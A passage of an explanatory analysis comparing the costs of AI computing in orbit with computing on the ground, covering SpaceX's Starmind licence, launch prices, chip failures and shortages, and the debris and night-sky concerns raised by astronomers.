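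The estimates are closer than the headlines suggest. When the cost of chips is included for both, all of them put computing in orbit at least 50% above computing on the ground at present launch prices. They differ on the 2030s. Forethought thinks orbit could become cheaper than the ground if Starship succeeds, and Bain expects the economics to begin to favour orbit by the mid-2030s, while BCG thinks orbit will remain slightly more expensive. I can't tell from the numbers who is right, because the answer depends on how long satellites keep working without repair, which nobody has tested on a large scale.

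### Speed, permits and cheap launches

SpaceX's main argument for orbit is that satellites are the fastest way to add computing, because electricity is becoming hard to find on Earth. Based on Bain's estimate and Forethought's ground cost, orbit would cost about $19 billion more per gigawatt over five years. At the rent in Anthropic's first agreement with SpaceX, a gigawatt brings in about $27 billion a year. If going to orbit got a company its computing a year sooner, the extra year of rent would more than cover the added cost, as long as rents stayed that high.

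But a company that can't get a grid connection can burn gas on site for about $0.6 billion a year more than grid power, or $3 billion over five years. xAI had its first machines running that way in 122 days. For speed to justify orbit, satellites would have to add capacity faster than gas turbines, and 145 launches a year would add only about 1.5 gigawatts. According to EconoTimes, Musk has said that SpaceX could add about 10 gigawatts on the ground in 2027, which suggests that expanding on the ground is still faster.

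Differences in permitting time could change this. The FCC took ten months to approve Starmind, while planning and permits for a conventional power plant in PJM's territory take at least three and a half years. If courts or local opposition stopped companies from using gas turbines, computing in orbit would become more attractive. Bain says the strongest sign of demand for orbital computing would be a sustained slowdown in building on the ground.

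SpaceX also has an advantage that no other AI company has, because it can launch hardware at cost instead of paying a launch company's price. Forethought estimates that cost at $93 per kilogram if SpaceX uses each part of Starship ten times, $51 at 25 uses and $19 at 100. Reuse can't bring it below about $13, which covers fuel and ground operations. Falcon boosters typically fly about 15 times and the record is 33, so 25 flights is plausible for Starship's lower stage. The upper stage is harder to reuse because it has to survive re-entry from orbit.

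At $93 per kilogram, launching an AI1 would cost SpaceX about $200,000. A rival that paid $240 per kilogram, the highest price Google considers for a reusable Starship, would spend about $510,000 to launch a satellite of the same weight. Starcloud is designing its next satellite for Starship, so it depends on what SpaceX, a competitor, charges. SpaceX's advantage is smaller if rockets are scarce, because it then gives up a sale each time it uses a launch for Starmind.

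BCG expects orbital data centres to win 10 to 15% of the AI data centre market by 2040 despite costing more. Some customers have a reason to pay extra, such as governments that don't want sensitive data to cross foreign networks, or companies that process satellite images. But BCG regards work that can tolerate delays, such as translating documents in bulk, as a much larger market, and customers for that work have no obvious reason to pay more to have it done in orbit.

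### Failed chips and scarce chips

Nobody can replace failed chips in orbit. Forethought estimates that an owner would need about 38% more satellite hardware and launches over five years to make up for them. That would cut the most SpaceX could spend on building and launching each AI1 satellite from $1.4 million to about $1 million. At a launch price of $100 per kilogram, SpaceX would have $0.8 million left to build it.

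The failure rate can matter more than the price of power. In BCG's middle scenario, lowering the failure rate from 30% to 10% saves an amount equal to about 30% of the cost of a ground site, compared with about 7% from free electricity.

A shortage of chips would also weaken the case for orbit. A chip does the same work wherever it is, so moving it to orbit adds no computing if there is enough power for it on the ground. SpaceX lists chips as one of the constraints on Starmind and plans to make its own in a joint factory with Tesla. Forethought thinks chip production may be the limiting factor by the time Starship is ready.

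At Forethought's price, 100 gigawatts of computing hardware would cost about $2.6 trillion a year, nearly three times everything Anthropic has committed to spend until 2045. The 1.5 gigawatts that 145 launches could carry would need $39 billion of chips, while the launches would cost SpaceX about $2 billion if it used each part of Starship ten times.

### Debris and the night sky

A million satellites would greatly increase the risk of collisions. If each one dodged objects as often as a Starlink satellite does, together they would make about 100,000 manoeuvres a day, and more crowded orbits would presumably require more. The astrophysicist Adam Becker calls the whole plan a fantasy and warns of "a cascading set of space junk collisions", in which the debris from one crash causes others (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *FCC says SpaceX can deploy 1 million satellites for data centers*).

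The FCC has accepted SpaceX's debris plan only for orbits below 600 kilometres, and SpaceX intends to put nearly all the satellites higher than that. Canales also reports that the FCC postponed a decision on whether SpaceX may leave dead satellites in high orbits or send them into orbit around the Sun. The alternative is to let them burn up in the atmosphere. With a million satellites that each last five years, about 550 would burn up every day, adding up to nearly 1,200 tonnes of material daily. Scientists are concerned about the pollution this could cause.

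The American Astronomical Society said it was "disheartened and dismayed" by the licence, which it expects to harm research and the public's view of the night sky. One expert told CBS News that the data centres would be visible from everybody's backyard (*Would filling space with orbital data centers ruin the night sky?*, 2026). The FCC ruled that effects on astronomy and the environment are outside its jurisdiction (Smith, *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*, 2026). It had already voted to exempt satellite licences from environmental review (SatNews, *FCC Votes to Exempt Satellite Licensing from NEPA Environmental Reviews*, 2026).

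The estimates for orbit leave out all of these costs because SpaceX wouldn't have to pay them, but they could still delay the project. Opponents in the United States and abroad are looking for ways to overturn the licence (Pultarova, 2026, *Pollution and collision risks*). A long legal dispute would weaken SpaceX's best argument for going to orbit, which is speed.
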